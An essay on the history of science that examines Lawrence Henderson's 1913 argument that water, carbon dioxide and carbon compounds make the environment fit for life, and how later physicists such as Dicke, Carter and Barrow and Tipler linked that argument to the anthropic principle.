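# Lawrence Henderson's The Fitness of the Environment and the anthropic principle

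## 1913: Henderson's argument that the environment is fit for life

In *The Fitness of the Environment* (1913), the Harvard biochemist Lawrence J. Henderson argued that water, carbon dioxide and the compounds of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen serve life better than any other known substances could. He also argued that natural selection cannot explain this, because selection changes organisms, not the properties of matter. He called the degree to which those properties favour life the "fitness of the environment", and set it beside the fitness that organisms gain by adaptation. In 1986 John Barrow and Frank Tipler called the book the foundation of the anthropic principle as applied to biochemistry (Gingerich 2007, *Revisiting The Fitness of the Environment*). In its modest form, that principle holds that whatever we observe must be compatible with our existence as observers.

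### From natural theology to blood chemistry

The idea was about eighty years old when Henderson took it up. In Britain in the 1830s it belonged to natural theology, the attempt to infer God's existence and character from the natural world. The Bridgewater Treatises, a series of books, were meant to show the power, wisdom and goodness of God in the creation. William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar, wrote the volume on astronomy and general physics (1833), and the physician William Prout wrote the one on chemistry, meteorology and digestion (1834).

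Whewell listed nineteen quantities and laws that seemed to him selected so that the world could support plants and animals. They range from the length of the year and the mass of the Earth to the elasticity of the ether, the medium through which physicists then thought light travelled. Seven of the nineteen concern water and its vapour. Most liquids contract steadily as they cool, but fresh water starts to expand a few degrees above its freezing point. If it kept contracting, Whewell argued, ice would cover much of the Earth. Prout saw the same property as an exception to a general law, made for a particular purpose, and thought it indicated design almost more than anything else. He also saw design in the proportion of sea to land and in the ocean being less dense than the Earth beneath it.

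Readers lost interest in such lists because of Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). Natural selection explained how organisms come to fit their surroundings, and biologists stopped asking whether the surroundings were themselves fit for life. Josiah Parsons Cooke, an older Harvard professor, was one of the few people who still asked. He pointed out in 1888 that adaptation presupposes conditions to adapt to, and he continued to use the properties of water as an argument for an intelligent cause. Henderson, who reprinted Whewell's whole list in a footnote, found it hard to understand how such ideas had been forgotten.

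Henderson came to this argument through laboratory work. Between 1906 and 1909, according to Cannon (1943), in *Biographical Memoir of Lawrence Joseph Henderson*, he published a series of papers on how blood stays close to neutral although the body keeps discharging acid into it. Carbonic acid, the weak acid that carbon dioxide forms in water, explained much of this. Together with its salts it forms a buffer, a solution that resists changes in acidity when acid or alkali is added, and a much stronger or weaker acid would work less well. Henderson was reluctant to attribute such a useful fact to chance. He could not attribute it to selection either, because carbon dioxide must have been present in the first organisms, whatever they were like, and its strength as an acid is a matter of chemistry. By his own account, he was stuck at this point for years because of the general belief that selection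 was enough to explain biological fitness. He got past it by thinking of fitness as a relation with two sides, so that an account of how the organism fits the environment covers only half of it.

Henderson added the qualification that organisms and the environment fit each other in different ways. A particular organism fits its own habitat, such as a pond or a desert, while the most general features of the environment fit the most general features of all organisms.

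### What counts as life, and what counts as its environment

To argue that the environment is fit for life, Henderson had to say what life needs. Basing those needs on terrestrial organisms would make the conclusion too easy to reach, since creatures that evolved in water will turn out to need water. He tried to avoid this by using a fixed, abstract definition of life. He proposed that a living thing is a mechanism that is complex in structure and function. It lasts, and a complex thing can last only if conditions inside and around it stay fairly steady, so it requires regulation. It is also active, so it must exchange matter and energy with its surroundings through metabolism. He included only complexity, regulation and metabolism, leaving out inheritance, evolution and consciousness, and admitted that the result was extremely meagre. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection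 independently of Darwin, had drawn up a fuller list of requirements in 1903 that included abundant water and the alternation of day and night. Henderson thought that such lists relied on analogy with the life we know.

The definition has the merit of naming no substance, but Henderson's evidence does not always keep to it. Some of his cases are effects that follow automatically from a property of matter, such as the steady temperature of the sea. Others are properties that organisms have evolved to exploit, such as the cooling power of sweat. He held that both kinds of evidence were free from fallacy if properly used. The second kind seems weaker, because organisms evolve to use whatever fluid they have, and organisms based on another liquid would presumably have evolved uses for its peculiar properties.

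He then reduced the environment to a few general features, as he had done with life. The Earth's size, its distance from the Sun, the shape of its orbit, the tilt of its axis and the proportion of land to sea all help to make it habitable, and the old treatises had cited them or could have. Henderson set them aside as probably accidental and somewhat uncommon. He wanted features that planets would generally have, and he kept only water and carbon dioxide.

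Henderson noted that the spectra of hot stars show hydrogen, those of cooler stars show carbon as well, and oxygen makes up about half the mass of the Earth's crust and atmosphere. As a body cools, carbon and hydrogen combine more readily with oxygen, so a young crust ought to acquire an atmosphere containing water and carbon dioxide, and volcanoes would add more. A planet also needs enough mass to hold its gases, a nearby sun, and rotation, since if one face were always turned away from the sun, the whole atmosphere would freeze onto the dark side. Henderson supposed that thousands of planets met these conditions. His guess about the elements was a good one. Gingerich remarks that some two decades later astronomers established that hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are three of the four most abundant elements in the cosmos.

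This step changes the kind of claim Henderson was making. Luck of location might explain why one planet is at a convenient distance from its sun when many others are not, but it cannot explain the specific heat of water, which is the same everywhere.

### Water

Henderson asked whether water is the fittest substance available. For each property, he looked up the values for other substances and checked whether water's was at or near the extreme. He saw that a list of water's good points, which Whewell had already produced, would not be enough, because a sceptic could reply that ammonia might do just as well in a different world.

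| Property | Water | Other substances | Benefit Henderson saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific heat (calories to warm 1 g by 1 °C) | 1.00 | alcohol 0.5–0.7; hexane 0.50; chloroform 0.24; liquid ammonia 1.23 | steadies the temperature of seas, climates and bodies |
| Latent heat of melting (calories per g) | about 80 | only ammonia higher | slows the freezing of seas and lakes |
| Latent heat of evaporation (calories per g) | about 536 | none known to be higher | cools the tropics and the skin |
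| Freezing point | 0 °C | ammonia −75 °C; hydrogen sulphide −86 °C; methane −186 °C | keeps the liquid warm enough for fast reactions |
| Surface tension (dynes per cm) | 75 | ammonia 41.8; ethyl alcohol 22; mercury 436 | raises water through soil |

Henderson's method works best for specific heat, because he could explain why few substances match water. According to a rough rule that Dulong and Petit found in 1819, every atom needs about the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. A gram of a substance made of light atoms contains more atoms, so it needs more heat. Water's average atomic weight is 6, and dividing the rule's constant, 6.4, by 6 gives a specific heat of 1.07, close to the true figure. Only substances made largely of hydrogen can do as well. Henderson conceded that the rule is loose, and most hydrocarbons fall well short of the values it predicts.

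A resting man of 75 kg gives off about 2,400 kilocalories a day. If he lost none of that heat and his body had the specific heat of water, he would warm by 2,400 ÷ (75 × 1) = 32 °C. With a specific heat of 0.5, he would warm by 64 °C, and his body would have to shed heat twice as fast to hold the same temperature. Henderson put the rise at 100 to 150 °C for a body with the heat capacity of "most substances", which implies a specific heat between 0.2 and 0.3, the range of glass, sugar and chloroform. Alcohol and hexane, at 0.5 or above, are fairer comparisons for a fluid body, and water's advantage over them is real but about half as large as Henderson made it look.

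The latent heats, the heat a substance takes up in melting or evaporating without getting warmer, work on a larger scale. Where water and ice are in contact, added heat melts ice and lost heat freezes water, so the temperature stays constant. Evaporation takes up heat in the tropics and releases it wherever the vapour condenses. Henderson's figure of 2.3 metres of water evaporated each year at the equator implies an average uptake of roughly 160 watts per square metre. He gave it as more than one horsepower, which is four or five times too much. The body also depends on evaporation in hot air, because it has no other way to lose heat once the surroundings are as warm as the skin.

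Henderson also used Whewell's favourite example, the expansion of water before it freezes. Because of this expansion, the coldest water in a lake rises, ice forms on top, and the water beneath stays liquid. If water kept contracting as it cooled, and ice were heavier than water, lakes would freeze from the bottom up, and summer warmth at the surface would hardly reach the ice. Count Rumford had shown how poorly heat travels down through water by boiling water in a vessel while ice lay trapped at the bottom. But the expansion before freezing disappears in salt water, as Henderson noted, and other substances besides water expand on freezing. The argument therefore applies much better to lakes and rivers than to the sea, where he thought life began.

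Henderson wrote that literally nothing compares with water as a solvent, though he added that nobody had collected the evidence. As indirect evidence, he noted that rivers carry nearly five billion tons of dissolved minerals to the sea each year, that the sea holds some thirty elements in detectable amounts, and that human urine contains dozens of distinct compounds in solution. Water also does little chemical damage to most of what it dissolves, so the cycle of rain and rivers can continue without using up the water.

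Salts dissolved in water split into ions, electrically charged particles that carry currents and react quickly. Ions of opposite charge attract each other and tend to recombine, but water weakens this attraction because its dielectric constant is among the highest known. On the theory of the day, three simple salts dissolved together would yield six kinds of ion and nine kinds of molecule, which Henderson counted as a gain in chemical variety. Surface tension lifts water four or five feet through soil, compared with two or three for most liquids. It also gathers dissolved substances onto the enormous internal surfaces of colloids, the finely divided materials that largely make up living cells.

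These properties are not all independent. Henderson observed that liquids with a high dielectric constant also tend to have a high latent heat of evaporation and to conduct heat well, so anyone who counts each maximum as a separate coincidence is likely to overcount. He had no theory of why these properties occur together. As Gingerich points out, quantum mechanics and the hydrogen bond were still years away, and Henderson knew water's qualities only as measured facts.

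### Carbon dioxide and the compounds of carbon

Carbon dioxide has fewer remarkable physical properties, and Henderson's case for it depends more on intermediate values than on extreme ones. At ordinary temperatures, a litre of water in contact with air takes up about as much of the gas as a litre of the air contains. The ratio is 1.8 at freezing point, 1.2 at 10 °C and 0.9 at 20 °C. For oxygen at freezing point it is 0.05, and for ammonia 1,299. Rain would wash a gas like ammonia out of the air, while a gas like oxygen barely enters water. Carbon dioxide divides about evenly between air and water, so it goes wherever water goes. Animals can also breathe it out. A man produces nearly two pounds of it a day, and Henderson could hardly imagine how the body would dispose of that much waste if it were not a gas.

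The buffer that had started him on the subject follows a short formula. The concentration of hydrogen ions, which measures acidity, equals a constant for the acid multiplied by the ratio of free acid to its salt:

[H⁺] = k × (carbonic acid ÷ bicarbonate)

For carbonic acid, Henderson took k as 0.0000003, close to the [H⁺] of neutral water, 0.0000001. A mixture of the acid and its salt in roughly similar amounts is therefore nearly neutral. On the pH scale, where each unit is a tenfold change in hydrogen ion concentration, the formula becomes pH = constant + log₁₀(bicarbonate ÷ acid).

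If the ratio of bicarbonate to carbonic acid falls by half, from 20:1 to 10:1 (roughly Henderson's figure for blood), its logarithm drops from 1.3 to 1.0 and the pH drops by 0.3. In a litre of solution containing 20 millimoles of bicarbonate and 1 millimole of carbonic acid, this would take 10 millimoles of hydrochloric acid, provided that the carbon dioxide formed escapes into the air. The same dose would take a litre of pure water from pH 7 to pH 2. If the gas could not escape, carbonic acid would build up in the solution and the pH would fall by about 1.3 instead of 0.3. Carbon dioxide escapes from an animal through its lungs and from the sea into the atmosphere.

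Henderson's table of constants shows that hydrogen sulphide and one of the salts of phosphoric acid come as close to the right strength as carbonic acid does. But phosphate is not a gas, and hydrogen sulphide is unstable and dissolves less conveniently. Henderson's claim is that carbonic acid combines the right strength, solubility and volatility, and that claim holds up well.

The third body of evidence is organic chemistry. Chemists knew 20,000 compounds of carbon in 1883 and more than 100,000 by 1902. A carbon atom can bond to four others, and carbon atoms link to one another in chains and rings. Chemists had already made chains of sixty in the laboratory. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly as atoms are added. By the count Henderson used, seven carbon atoms and sixteen hydrogens can be arranged in 9 ways, and fourteen carbons and thirty hydrogens in 1,855. Henderson considered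 that carbon might have more known compounds than other elements only because living things had given chemists so much carbon material to study. He answered that long chains are stable because attaching hydrogen or more carbon to a carbon atom hardly disturbs its other bonds, and that no other element in the periodic table is likely to behave the same way.

Henderson was especially struck by sugar. To make anything out of carbon dioxide and water, a plant must strip oxygen from them. One simple product is formaldehyde, which turns by itself into a mixture of sugars in alkaline solution. A sugar such as glucose then breaks up in faintly alkaline water into perhaps two hundred different substances. The first chemical step available to life thus leads directly to the greatest chemical variety he knew of. Digestion and tissue-building rely on hydrolysis, the splitting of large molecules by water.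 Hydrolysis involves almost no gain or loss of energy, so an organism can take its materials apart and rebuild them with little energy. Because hydrogen and carbon release so much heat when they burn, their compounds are excellent stores of energy.

### The tests of completeness

Near the end of the book, Henderson asked what he might have missed, beginning with substances that might replace water and carbon. He thought only ammonia was worth considering in place of water, and he granted that in many respects it might serve as well. But he objected that ammonia does not expand before freezing, as water does, that he could not imagine a planet with enormous quantities of it, and that a world of ammonia would lack the energy and chemical activity of oxygen. He considered silicon and boron in place of carbon. Carbon's oxide is a gas that dissolves in water, whereas silicon's is quartz, an inert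 rock, and boron's is not much more mobile. The case against silicon is strong, but the case against ammonia depends partly on what Henderson could imagine and partly on a preference for life that burns its food in oxygen, which his definition of life does not require. Chemists have since reconsidered other solvents.

Next he turned to the phase rule of the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. The rule describes a material system at equilibrium by its components (roughly, its independent chemical ingredients), its phases (its uniform solid, liquid or gaseous parts), and its temperature, pressure and concentrations. Henderson found that water and carbon dioxide contributed something under nearly all of these headings. For example, water readily exists in three phases at once, and it dissolves many substances, which increases the number of components. The check is sensible for physical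 chemistry, but it gives little information about how fast processes happen, and an organism with a metabolism is not at equilibrium.

He also read through the index of Landolt and Börnstein's tables, the standard compendium of physical and chemical data, and listed nineteen properties that he had not discussed. He dismissed most of them as irrelevant given what was then known, and some, such as the angles of crystals, plainly are. He passed over viscosity, which is on the list, without comment, although it affects how hard a heart must pump and how quickly dissolved food can spread through a cell.

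Henderson concluded that the fitness of the environment is "both real and unique". He argued that no other elements or compounds shared more than a small part of these advantages, and that none of the properties he had examined was seriously inferior to the same property in other substances. Together, he held, these properties made the environment as fit as possible for a complex, regulated and active mechanism. He thought that so much agreement between matter and life needed an explanation, and took it as a sign of order in nature.

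Early in the book, Henderson himself raised the most serious objection to his argument, that other substances might have groups of advantages that water lacks. He replied that physics recognises only a few important properties, that fewer still matter to the kind of mechanism he had defined, and that science already knew nearly all of those and knew they were biologically important.

The reply has some force, since physical properties are limited in number and any substitute for water would need a good heat capacity and wide solvent power. The claim that science already knew which properties matter is weaker. Physiologists had learned this by studying organisms made mostly of water, so their list was bound to favour what water does well. Henderson also had no way of weighing one advantage against another. Ammonia has a higher specific heat and latent heat of melting than water, and a long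 footnote in his own book cites the chemist E. C. Franklin as saying that it dissolves carbon compounds far better than water does. That solvent power is hard to reconcile with the statement that water is nowhere seriously inferior, and it might matter a good deal for life built from carbon compounds. Henderson's figures do support a narrower conclusion, that no rival known in 1913 matched the whole set of properties he had chosen. To show that the fitness was the greatest possible, he would have had to work out what a complex, regulated mechanism could do in ammonia, which nobody had tried.

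## 1913 to 1958: Purpose in nature without a designer

In "Life and the Cosmos", the last chapter of his book, Henderson split the problem of explaining the fitness he had found into two questions. The first was why so many unusual properties occur together in carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and in water and carbon dioxide. The second was why those properties all favour life. A chemical law that linked water's heat capacity to its solvent power would explain why the two occur together, but not why the combination suits organisms.

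Henderson had already ruled out natural selection, and his footnotes to this chapter give two further reasons. Selection needs things that vary, and the properties of the elements do not. It also needs success or failure to affect whatever varies, but the environment was fit for life before any organisms existed to influence it.

Henderson also rejected chance. He wrote that there was "not one chance in countless millions of millions" that the three elements would have these properties together unless some natural law connected them. He thought it just as unlikely that the properties would favour life without a cause. He considered a connecting law conceivable, though chemists were far from finding one, but he found no clue in existing knowledge to why the properties favoured life. He wanted something "logically resembling natural selection", an automatic process that works only through matter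 and energy.

### Testing the claim about chance

Estimating a chance requires a list of possible outcomes and some idea of how likely each is, and Henderson had neither. His tables compare water with other real substances, so they can show how rare a high specific heat is among known chemicals. But every substance in the tables obeys the same laws of nature, so the comparison cannot show how likely it was that those laws would allow a substance like water.

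His later remarks did not fill the gap. In 1916, replying to a critic, he put aside other possible forms of matter as "vain speculations". By 1921, according to the historian of science Fry (1995) in *Evolution in Thermodynamic Perspective*, Henderson believed that one could imagine innumerable other original conditions. One cannot calculate a probability without alternatives to consider, and if there are innumerable alternatives, one has to know which of them would allow life and how much weight to give each.

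The claim also treats linked properties as separate coincidences. Suppose that ten of water's properties each have a 1 in 10 chance of being as favourable as they are. If the ten are independent, the chance of getting them all is (1/10)¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If a single cause produces all ten, the chance is 1 in 10. With three independent causes, about 1 in 1,000 substances would have the whole set by luck. The chance therefore depends on the number of independent causes, which Henderson did not know.

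Henderson partly recognized this. He knew that some properties of liquids go together, and he thought many others were probably linked to them. He also found it unsurprising that light elements, which collect in a planet's atmosphere, should be unusual in several ways. But he doubted that the theories of his day could also explain water's solvent power, its expansion near freezing and the solubility of carbon dioxide, and he did not revise the enormous odds.

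Franklin's results for ammonia were a further hint. Like water, ammonia has high specific and latent heats, a boiling point far above those of similar compounds, and a fairly high dielectric constant. Two substances are more likely to share so many unusual properties through a common cause than by chance.

That cause is the hydrogen bond, which chemists began to describe around 1920. The oxygen atom in a water molecule draws electrons away from the two hydrogen atoms and leaves them slightly positive, so each attracts the oxygen of a neighbouring molecule. Heat must loosen these attractions before ice can melt or water can evaporate, which is why the latent heats are high and why water has high freezing and boiling points for such a light molecule. Loosening them also absorbs some of the heat added to liquid water, which raises the specific heat. The same attractions pull the surface together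 and help neighbouring molecules line up in an electric field, which raises the dielectric constant. In ice they hold the molecules in an open framework that takes up more room than the liquid, so ice floats. Ammonia also forms hydrogen bonds, but they are weaker.

A writer in Science in Christian Perspective later conceded that the properties of water Henderson had considered teleological "merely reflect the uniqueness of the hydrogen bond", and looked for evidence of a cosmic mind in DNA instead.

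The hydrogen bond explains much of why water's unusual properties occur together, and Henderson was right to expect a law connecting them. It does not explain carbon's long chains or the strength of carbonic acid, which depend on other facts about how atoms share electrons. It also does not explain why these properties favour life, since the physics of the bond does not require its effects to be useful to organisms. Henderson did not discuss that observers can exist only where conditions permit them, a fact that later became central to the debate.

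### The argument against vitalism

Henderson could not explain the fitness of the environment, but he thought it could settle a dispute in biology. Vitalists held that a special force or tendency directs living things. The German biologist Hans Driesch called it entelechy. The French philosopher Henri Bergson attributed the course of evolution to an original "vital impetus" that passes from one generation to the next.

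By 1913 vitalists had given up many of their claims, because chemists had made organic compounds in the laboratory and the conservation of energy ruled out a vital force that did physical work. They still argued for a tendency that sets the direction of development while physical and chemical processes do everything else. Henderson admitted that vitalists could still point to some unexplained phenomena. Natural selection did not seem to explain how a freshwater polyp, cut in two, can grow back whole from one half.

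Henderson argued that the vitalists' reasoning applied to inorganic matter as well as to organisms. They inferred that something must direct organisms because mechanism explains only part of their fitness. But the environment is also fit, and natural selection explains none of its fitness, so the same reasoning would require a directing tendency in inorganic matter and lead to "impetus or entelechies everywhere". Vitalists could hardly reply that the tendency in organisms was special, since they had accepted that physics and chemistry account for every physical difference between a living body and a lifeless one. Vitalism would then identify nothing peculiar to life and become "mere universal teleology". Henderson added that physicists need no such tendency to describe how a solar system forms, so biologists should not need one either.

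Bergson thought that life could in theory have used some element other than carbon, and that it probably exists around all the stars in forms we cannot picture. Henderson objected that Bergson had assumed that energy matters to life but the choice of materials does not. If water and carbon compounds have even part of the importance Henderson gave them, that choice matters a great deal.

The argument is weaker against a vitalist who starts from regeneration, because water does nothing comparable. Henderson quoted the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond on one possible parallel, the regrowth of damaged crystals, but du Bois-Reymond did not think it made regeneration in animals any easier to understand. Driesch had come close to Henderson's own idea when he admitted, in a passage Henderson quoted, that there might be a general harmony between organic and inorganic nature, but he said he could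 think of its purpose only in human terms.

### The architect and the house

Having rejected vitalism, Henderson saw two possible accounts of fitness. One was an unknown mechanistic explanation that covers both organisms and their environment. The other was a tendency that runs alongside mechanism without interfering with it. He thought that science could not choose between these accounts, and he doubted that they were really alternatives. He still defended the idea of a parallel tendency against the usual scientific objections, but warned that in doing so he was leaving science for metaphysics.

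Henderson compared a tendency in nature to an architect's design for a house. One can describe the building of the house in purely physical terms without mentioning the design, yet the design helps to determine the result. A tendency in nature could do the same if it met three conditions. It would have to be impossible to weigh or measure, since otherwise it would be one more physical influence. It could never vary, because a change would reveal it. It would also have to be present at the very beginning, before any mechanism had started to act. Matter and energy would then have had the power to organise the universe from the start, and "assuredly not by chance".

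Henderson thought that scientists could accept this without much trouble. Most of them already left the existence of the universe and the existence of life as riddles, and this would add only one more. He also quoted the Harvard philosopher Josiah Royce, whose help he acknowledged in the preface. Royce had written that an evolution described moment by moment is only moving matter, but that someone who views it as a whole, like a listener at a symphony, seems to see a story.

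The comparison with a house has a weakness. An architect's plan works through the physical process, because builders read the drawings, and we know from other evidence that architects exist. But no observation could distinguish a tendency that met Henderson's conditions from matter simply having the properties it has. Fry makes the related criticism that a teleology placed outside time, as a changeless feature of the universe, is sterile as an explanation of evolution.

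An architect also suggests a designer, but Henderson declined to infer one. He wrote that anyone who wished could take the fitness of the environment as proof of supernatural design, but that this would add nothing to scientific knowledge of the facts. He thought science had "put the old teleology to death", and that no scientist needed to have an opinion about the ghost that remained.

Henderson ended the book by concluding that biologists could now regard the universe "in its very essence as biocentric", and he considered this a scientific conclusion. He meant that the properties of matter and the course of cosmic evolution are closely tied to the structure and activities of living things. Humans have no special place in the argument. The conclusion is reasonable if it means that biologists should pay attention to the properties of matter, but his chemical evidence is not enough to support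 the words "in its very essence".

### *The Order of Nature*

Henderson continued the argument in an article, "The Teleology of Inorganic Nature" (1916), and in a second book, *The Order of Nature* (1917). According to Cannon, Henderson left biology aside in the book and asked what carbon, hydrogen and oxygen contribute to the evolution of material systems in general.

He relied again on Gibbs's phase rule, which in its usual form is:

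F = C − P + 2

Here C is the number of components, P the number of phases, and F the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can change independently while the phases remain in equilibrium. For liquid water alone, C and P are both 1, so F is 2, and temperature and pressure can each change freely. When ice, liquid and vapour are present together, P is 3 and F is 0, so temperature and pressure are both fixed. Other things being equal, more phases make a system more stable and more components make it less stable.

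Henderson pictured the molten Earth as a single, highly unstable system with few phases and ninety or more components. As the planet cooled, it produced many different, relatively stable systems, such as streams, oceans and soils. He argued that carbon, hydrogen and oxygen gave this process the greatest possible "freedom" because they form a huge number of compounds and take part in a huge number of reactions.

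This broader claim fits poorly with the word "biocentric". In Cannon's summary, the resulting environment is the fittest possible for durable mechanisms, "whether living beings or steam engines". If the same properties suit both, they favour stable and varied systems in general, including living ones.

Henderson repeated the argument from chance in the new book. He called the chance that the whole set of properties had arisen by accident "almost infinitely small", meaning smaller than any probability worth considering in practice. He said the same of the chance that each property would contribute as much as possible to the freedom of evolution. He still gave no range of possible properties. He concluded from these odds that the properties of the elements and the freedom of evolution were causally connected. Because the properties came before evolution, which could not have changed them, he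 described them as "in some intelligible sense a preparation" for it. He added in a footnote that "design and purpose are not in question".

It is hard to see what "preparation" means here. The properties of the elements affect how planets develop through ordinary causation, but calling them a preparation suggests that they exist for the sake of the result, which is the idea of purpose that the footnote excludes. Henderson also said that the connection was "merely a relationship" and in no way mechanical, but he did not make clear what other kind of connection it was.

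According to the Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Lawrence J. Henderson (1878–1942)*, Henderson used "teleology" to mean order or harmonious unity, and his theory had no place for final causes or entelechy. The historian John Parascandola, whose work Fry cites, considered the organised system the basic idea in all of Henderson's work, from blood chemistry to sociology. In Henderson's sense, a teleological universe is one that has been organised from the start.

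When Henderson lectured in Paris, he was asked whether the original laws of nature might be the means by which an intelligence governs the world. In the discussion, published in 1921, he answered, "I do not see how it will be possible to know it," and then, "I stop at that observation." He did say he believed very strongly that the universe had always had a structure and was never chaotic. Fry, quoted in the Whitehead Encyclopedia, concluded that Henderson had no clear idea whether teleology belongs to the world or reflects the limits of human reason.

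Fry connects this uncertainty with the origin of life. Mechanists of the period attributed it to chance, and she sees Henderson's teleology as a reaction against that view. Henderson knew of no biological chemist who could imagine how a cell might arise mechanically, and he had no theory of how matter could organise itself. He also wavered about how closely life and matter were connected, writing that cosmic and biological evolution are one, but also that they are two processes that independently produce matching kinds of fitness.

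The difference matters for explaining why the properties favour life. If organisms arose from the chemistry of water and carbon, it is no great coincidence that they suit those materials, since they had to work with them. But this does not explain why matter can produce complex organisms at all.

### Readers up to 1958

Physiologists found the chemistry useful. William Bayliss referred to the book many times in his popular textbook *Principles of General Physiology* (1915), and Alfred Lotka drew on Henderson's data in *Elements of Physical Biology* (1925). *Locating “fitness” and L. J. Henderson* (Mendelsohn, 2007) lists 1913 reviews by R. S. Lillie in *Science* and by the biologist Raymond Pearl in *The Dial*. Pearl titled his review "Natural theology without theistic implications", which accurately describes Henderson's last chapter.

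Philosophers and psychologists argued more about the teleology. The American psychologist Edwin Holt criticised Henderson's reasoning, and Henderson replied that some of the criticism concerned the structure of knowledge and was not altogether relevant. Holt answered in *On the Locus of Teleology* that his point was about the correct use of concepts within science. Holt's objection has some force, since Henderson removed purpose from the meaning of "teleology" but continued to use words such as "preparation".

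Driesch discussed Henderson's theory in 1922, and the Whitehead Encyclopedia cites Driesch and Fry for the label "mechanistic teleology". The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead was more enthusiastic. In *Process and Reality* (1929) he called *The Fitness of the Environment*, *The Order of Nature* and Henderson's later book on blood "fundamental for any discussion" of the order of nature.

Some religious writers saw a chance to revive the design argument. Johnson, in *Is the Design Argument Dead*, thought the subject of Darwinism and design was worn out and that only new scientific developments or a new philosophical standpoint could justify reopening it. He mentioned Henderson's work in that connection, although Henderson had refused to draw a conclusion about design.

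Evolutionary biologists mostly continued to take the environment for granted. Fry reports that the Cambridge zoologist Carl Pantin later remarked that the word "environment" does not appear in the index of Julian Huxley's *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), one of the standard surveys of the field. Beacon Press reprinted *The Fitness of the Environment* in 1958, with an introduction by the Harvard biochemist George Wald.

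## 1961 to 1986: The anthropic principle and Barrow and Tipler's reading of Henderson

Modern anthropic reasoning grew out of a puzzle in cosmology. The physicist Paul Dirac noticed in *The Cosmological Constants* (1937) that the age of the universe, measured in a unit of time built from the properties of the electron, is about 10³⁹. The electrical attraction between a proton and an electron is stronger than their gravitational attraction by about the same factor. Dirac doubted that two such large numbers would agree by accident. Since the universe is getting older, he concluded that the second number must also be growing, and so gravity must be slowly weakening.

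Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, replied in 1961 that the agreement depends on when someone looks. Physicists are made partly of carbon, which stars make and scatter when they die, so no physicist could have existed before some stars had died. Physicists also need a star that is still shining, and in the distant future none will be. They should therefore expect to find a universe roughly as old as a star can get. Dicke wrote that its age is "not a random choice from a wide range of possible choices", a phrase the cosmologist George Ellis quotes in a note on the history of the subject.

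The algebra is short. Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, gives Dicke's rough estimate of how long a star lasts:

T ≈ (ħ/Mc²) × (ħc/GM²)

Here M is the mass of the proton, c the speed of light, G the gravitational constant and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. The first bracket is a tiny unit of time. The second is a pure number, about 2 × 10³⁸, that measures how weak gravity is. If an observer lives when the universe is about as old as a star, the universe's age in those units will be close to that number, and gravity need not change. The match is loose, because the present age is nearer 10⁴² units, but a factor of a few thousand is small beside numbers of this size. Dicke had explained why the two numbers are similar, but not why they are so large.

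Dirac replied that on Dicke's view habitable planets could exist only for a limited time, and that he preferred the view that allowed life to continue forever. His preference is not evidence, and later work counted against gravity weakening at the rate he proposed.

Dicke had identified an observation selection effect, a bias in what we observe that arises because observers can exist only under certain conditions. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, Barrow and Tipler (1986) compare ignoring such effects to a ratcatcher concluding that all rats are more than six inches long because he has never caught a shorter one, when his traps may be unable to catch shorter rats.

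### Carter's two principles and Pantin's many universes

Brandon Carter, a physicist at Cambridge, named this kind of reasoning in 1973, at a meeting in Poland for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. Copernicus had taught astronomers not to assume that they were at the centre of the universe. In the printed talk, *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter objected to stretching that lesson into a dogma that our situation cannot be special in any way. He wrote that what we can expect to observe is restricted "by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers".

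He distinguished two forms of the principle. The weak anthropic principle is that our position in space and time is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". Dicke's argument is an example. The strong anthropic principle is that the universe as a whole, including constants of physics such as the strength of gravity, must "admit the creation of observers within it at some stage".

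Readers have disagreed ever since about the word "must" in the strong principle. The philosopher John Leslie, in *Anthropic Prediction*, takes it as an inference that since we are observers, our universe must be one that permits them. Barrow and Tipler take it as a claim about what kinds of universe are possible, and they call it speculative. On Leslie's reading, the strong principle is obviously true but explains nothing until one adds that there are many universes with different constants. Carter added this in 1974, though he said he would prefer that physicists derive the constants from a deeper theory. Thirty years later, in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, he complained that people had used his term for the idea that the universe was made for our kind of life, which he called a "finality principle" and rejected. He also doubted that "anthropic" was the right word, since he had meant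 to include any extraterrestrials with comparable intelligence.

The weak principle can affect the choice between theories, although taken alone it is nearly a tautology, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books dismissed it as a trivial one. In the steady-state theory, a rival of the big bang, the universe has no beginning and always looks much the same. That theory gives no reason to expect the timescale of cosmic expansion to resemble the lifetime of a star. In a big bang universe, by Dicke's reasoning, any observer is likely to find this resemblance. The resemblance therefore favours the big bang, and Barrow and Tipler point out that astronomers could have used it against the steady-state theory before other evidence ruled that theory out.

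Between Dicke's paper and Carter's talk, the zoologist Carl Pantin applied similar reasoning to the properties of matter. Barrow and Tipler quote him from the 1965 volume *Biology and Personality*. Pantin saw that being amazed at the convenient properties of water or carbon leads to no testable prediction. He suggested that if we knew our universe was one of an indefinite number with varying properties, we could invoke "a solution analogous to the principle of Natural Selection". Only some universes would suit life, and observers could exist only in those.

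Pantin's proposal comes close to the counterpart of natural selection that Henderson had looked for. It only partly resembles Darwin's theory, because Pantin's universes vary but do not reproduce, and nothing improves from one to the next. Pantin also saw that his proposal left open why any combination of physical constants should allow life. The passage does not mention Henderson, and Barrow and Tipler do not connect the two men. Pantin could still be read as answering Henderson, since water and carbon were Henderson's subject and Pantin had noticed how little evolutionary biologists said about the environment.

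### What Barrow and Tipler made of Henderson

The cosmologists Barrow and Tipler discussed Henderson in a chapter on modern teleology and returned to his subject in a long chapter on biochemistry. They called his work, as updated by later biochemists such as George Wald, the foundation of the anthropic principle in biochemistry. They were impressed that he had worked before quantum mechanics, from principles general enough to still hold after it.

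Barrow and Tipler's portrait of Henderson is sympathetic but not always consistent. In their main discussion, they describe him as opposing vitalism, accepting natural selection and remaining agnostic about a designer. Earlier in the book, they list him with the astrophysicist Fred Hoyle among scientists who took seriously the idea of a universe "designed" to produce observers. The main discussion is right, since Henderson declined to infer design. They also write that he showed water to be necessary for any sort of life, then a few lines later that he never said life would be impossible without hydrogen, oxygen and carbon. The second statement is accurate, since Henderson argued that these materials are the fittest, which leaves open the possibility that less fit ones might also support life.

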